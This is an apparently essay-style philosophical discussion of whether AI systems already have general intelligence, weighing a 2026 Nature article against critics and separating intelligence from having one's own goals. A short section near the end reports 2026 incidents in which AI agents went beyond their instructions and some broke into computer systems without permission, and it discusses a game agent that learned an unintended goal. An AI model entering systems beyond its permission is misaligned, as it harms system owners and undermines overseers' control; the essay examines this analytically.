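Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI systems with general intelligence already exist. They define it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the university, they consider three levels of evidence. The first includes ordinary conversation, the second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving, and the third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that few humans reach the third.

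They concede that these models do not form independent goals or start anything unprompted. But they answer that "intelligence does not require autonomy", as quoted in a reader's comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the article by the philosophy website Daily Nous. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers but only when asked. They think people conflate intelligence with autonomy because humans have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility instead.

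The reader, Will Conner, was shocked that the objection was dismissed so quickly. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to new situations and pursue them flexibly. An example of an intelligent oracle does not refute this, because an oracle might be intelligent without being generally intelligent.

Conner is right that the answer is too short, but "new goals" can mean two things. Astra formed new goals in the games of ARC-AGI-3, where it had to work out what counted as winning. These goals served a larger one that people had given it, which was to do well in the game. Current systems have some of what Conner asks for if he means goals of that kind. But if he means goals that serve nothing people asked for, he still has to explain why general intelligence needs them.

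Some human cases support the *Nature* article here. A codebreaker conscripted in wartime works on messages that other people choose, for a purpose she may not share, but nobody thinks her intelligence belongs to the army. One could object that she has only set her own goals aside, but she does not rely on those goals to break the code.

People with a rare brain injury come closer to the oracle. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described patients with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, who could sit for hours without starting anything. Some said their minds were empty. When someone else gave them tasks, several scored at or near normal on intelligence tests. These patients had nearly stopped setting goals but could still solve problems. They had developed their abilities before the injury, though, so their cases do not show that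 anyone could become intelligent without goals.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that the *Nature* article changes what AGI has always meant. They say the original definitions required autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, whereas language models lack persistent goals and depend on people to formulate, evaluate and correct their tasks. The main definition they cite, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, concerns an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. But Legg and Hutter's agent gets its rewards from the environment, so its goals come from outside too. Their definition requires an agent to pursue goals well but doesn't specify whose goals they must be.

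Part of this reply is also weaker now. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted the Erdős problems that models had solved by then, because the solutions mostly recombined known techniques and some of the problems were merely obscure. That objection is harder to make about the conjectures Astra settled later in the year, but the point about who formulates the tasks still holds.

### Is behaviour enough?

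Other critics think Chen and his colleagues rely too much on what the models produce. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, commented on Daily Nous that a large enough table of questions and answers could handle any typed conversation. He said such a table would not be intelligent, and "only the people who programmed it were". Like Chollet's table of game situations, this example shows that good answers alone do not prove intelligence. But the table is unintelligent because somebody worked out every answer beforehand. Giving it goals of its own would not make it more intelligent, so the example does not support the view that intelligence needs autonomy.

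Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, compares AI to stage magic. However good the trick, we know it is only simulated magic because the magician's methods could not produce the real thing. Feser argues that computers likewise only simulate intelligence, because they process the shapes of words without access to their meanings. But the comparison fails when the results are real. A magician who appears to saw a woman in half has not done so, whereas a program that appears to prove a theorem may have produced a proof that anyone can check, though Feser can still deny that the program understood it.

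In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that we infer intelligence in people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas engineers know that language models work by predicting tokens. But knowing this does not explain how a model found a particular proof, and a complete explanation of the brain would not make people any less intelligent.

### Strange intelligence

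The commentator Daniel Story noticed that Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then accuse critics of bias towards humans for saying that intelligence requires a body. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence is a mix of different abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

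Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develop this into a theory. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so intelligences do not line up on a single scale with humans somewhere in the middle. Humans do badly in most places in the universe, including the deep sea and the inside of a star. An AI system can therefore be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others without being more or less intelligent overall.

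Chilson and Schwitzgebel use image classifiers as an example. These programs can mislabel a photograph after a change too slight for a person to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people cannot see, though critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs never understood anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which we do not treat as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. They are equally cautious about successes, since a high score on an IQ test, for example, does not show that a machine has the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people. This also counts against the three levels in the *Nature* article, since a model might make a revolutionary discovery and still fail at something a child can do.

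Their definition of intelligence requires a system to have goals, but not to have chosen them. They say that an AI's goals come from its makers rather than from itself, and they list this among the things that make it the strangest intelligence we have met, but they do not take it as a reason to deny that it is intelligent.

### Unintended means and unintended goals

Some people think AI systems already have goals of their own, because these systems do things nobody asked for. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond their instructions, and some broke into computer systems they had no permission to enter. Whether this shows that the agents had their own goals depends on what they were trying to achieve.

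People use AI agents so that they do not have to specify every step. According to *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a person supplies the end goal and the constraints, and the system develops the means. For example, a passenger in a driverless taxi gives an address and lets the car choose the route. If the car cuts across a park, it has chosen a means the passenger did not want, but it is still going to the address the passenger gave.

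A boy whose mother sends him out for milk might climb over a neighbour's fence to get to the shop faster. He has disobeyed her, but he is still doing what she sent him to do. If he spends the money on comics, he is pursuing a goal of his own. One could test which of these an agent is doing by removing the reason for the shortcut. If it breaks into a computer only when this helps with its task, the break-in is probably a means to that task. If it keeps breaking in when the task has changed, or when this makes it do the task worse, it is pursuing something else.

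A machine can learn a goal its designers did not intend without having chosen that goal itself. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, although they had rewarded it for getting the coin. This unintended goal was still a product of their training, and the program could not evaluate whether going right was worth doing. People don't choose all their desires either, but they can decide whether to act on them, as when someone with a sweet tooth decides to eat less sugar.

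### Part of intelligence or a separate property?

Autonomy is partly a skill. A system can be good or bad at working out what the real problem is, noticing that a question makes no sense, and knowing which of ten ideas deserves another month of work. A system that is bad at these things is less intelligent in that respect, as were the agents that gave up too early on their research papers. To this extent the critics of the *Nature* article are right, and audits like those of Richardson and colleagues could show how much a system has improved.

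Having one's own reasons for caring about the problem is different. McCormack and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction, from her writing on computer art, between two kinds of autonomy. One is self-organisation, in which a system's parts produce its behaviour without outside control. The other is the intentional autonomy that people have, which involves beliefs, desires and choices. McCormack and colleagues suggest that software with intentional autonomy might have to decide to make art, instead of making it because somebody programmed it to.

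Choosing its own problems would not by itself make a model better at solving them. Suppose a company connects a model to a device that picks a problem at random every morning and tells the model to start. The model begins work without anyone asking, but it is no better at solving problems than it was the day before. Suppose instead that the model came to care about prime numbers in whatever way a mathematician does. It might work on them for longer, but its first proof would be no better or worse than if someone had assigned the problem.

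Caring may still matter for becoming intelligent. Children learn a great deal because they want things, and a machine that wanted nothing might stop learning as soon as people stopped giving it exercises. If enactivists are right, machines with nothing at stake should keep failing to adapt where animals succeed. Di Paolo's robot is a small piece of evidence against this, and Astra's performance in games without instructions is a larger one, since neither system had anything at stake.

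Intelligence and having goals of one's own are therefore best treated as separate properties. A machine without its own goals may still have worked out its answers for itself, just as the codebreaker did for an army she had not chosen to join.
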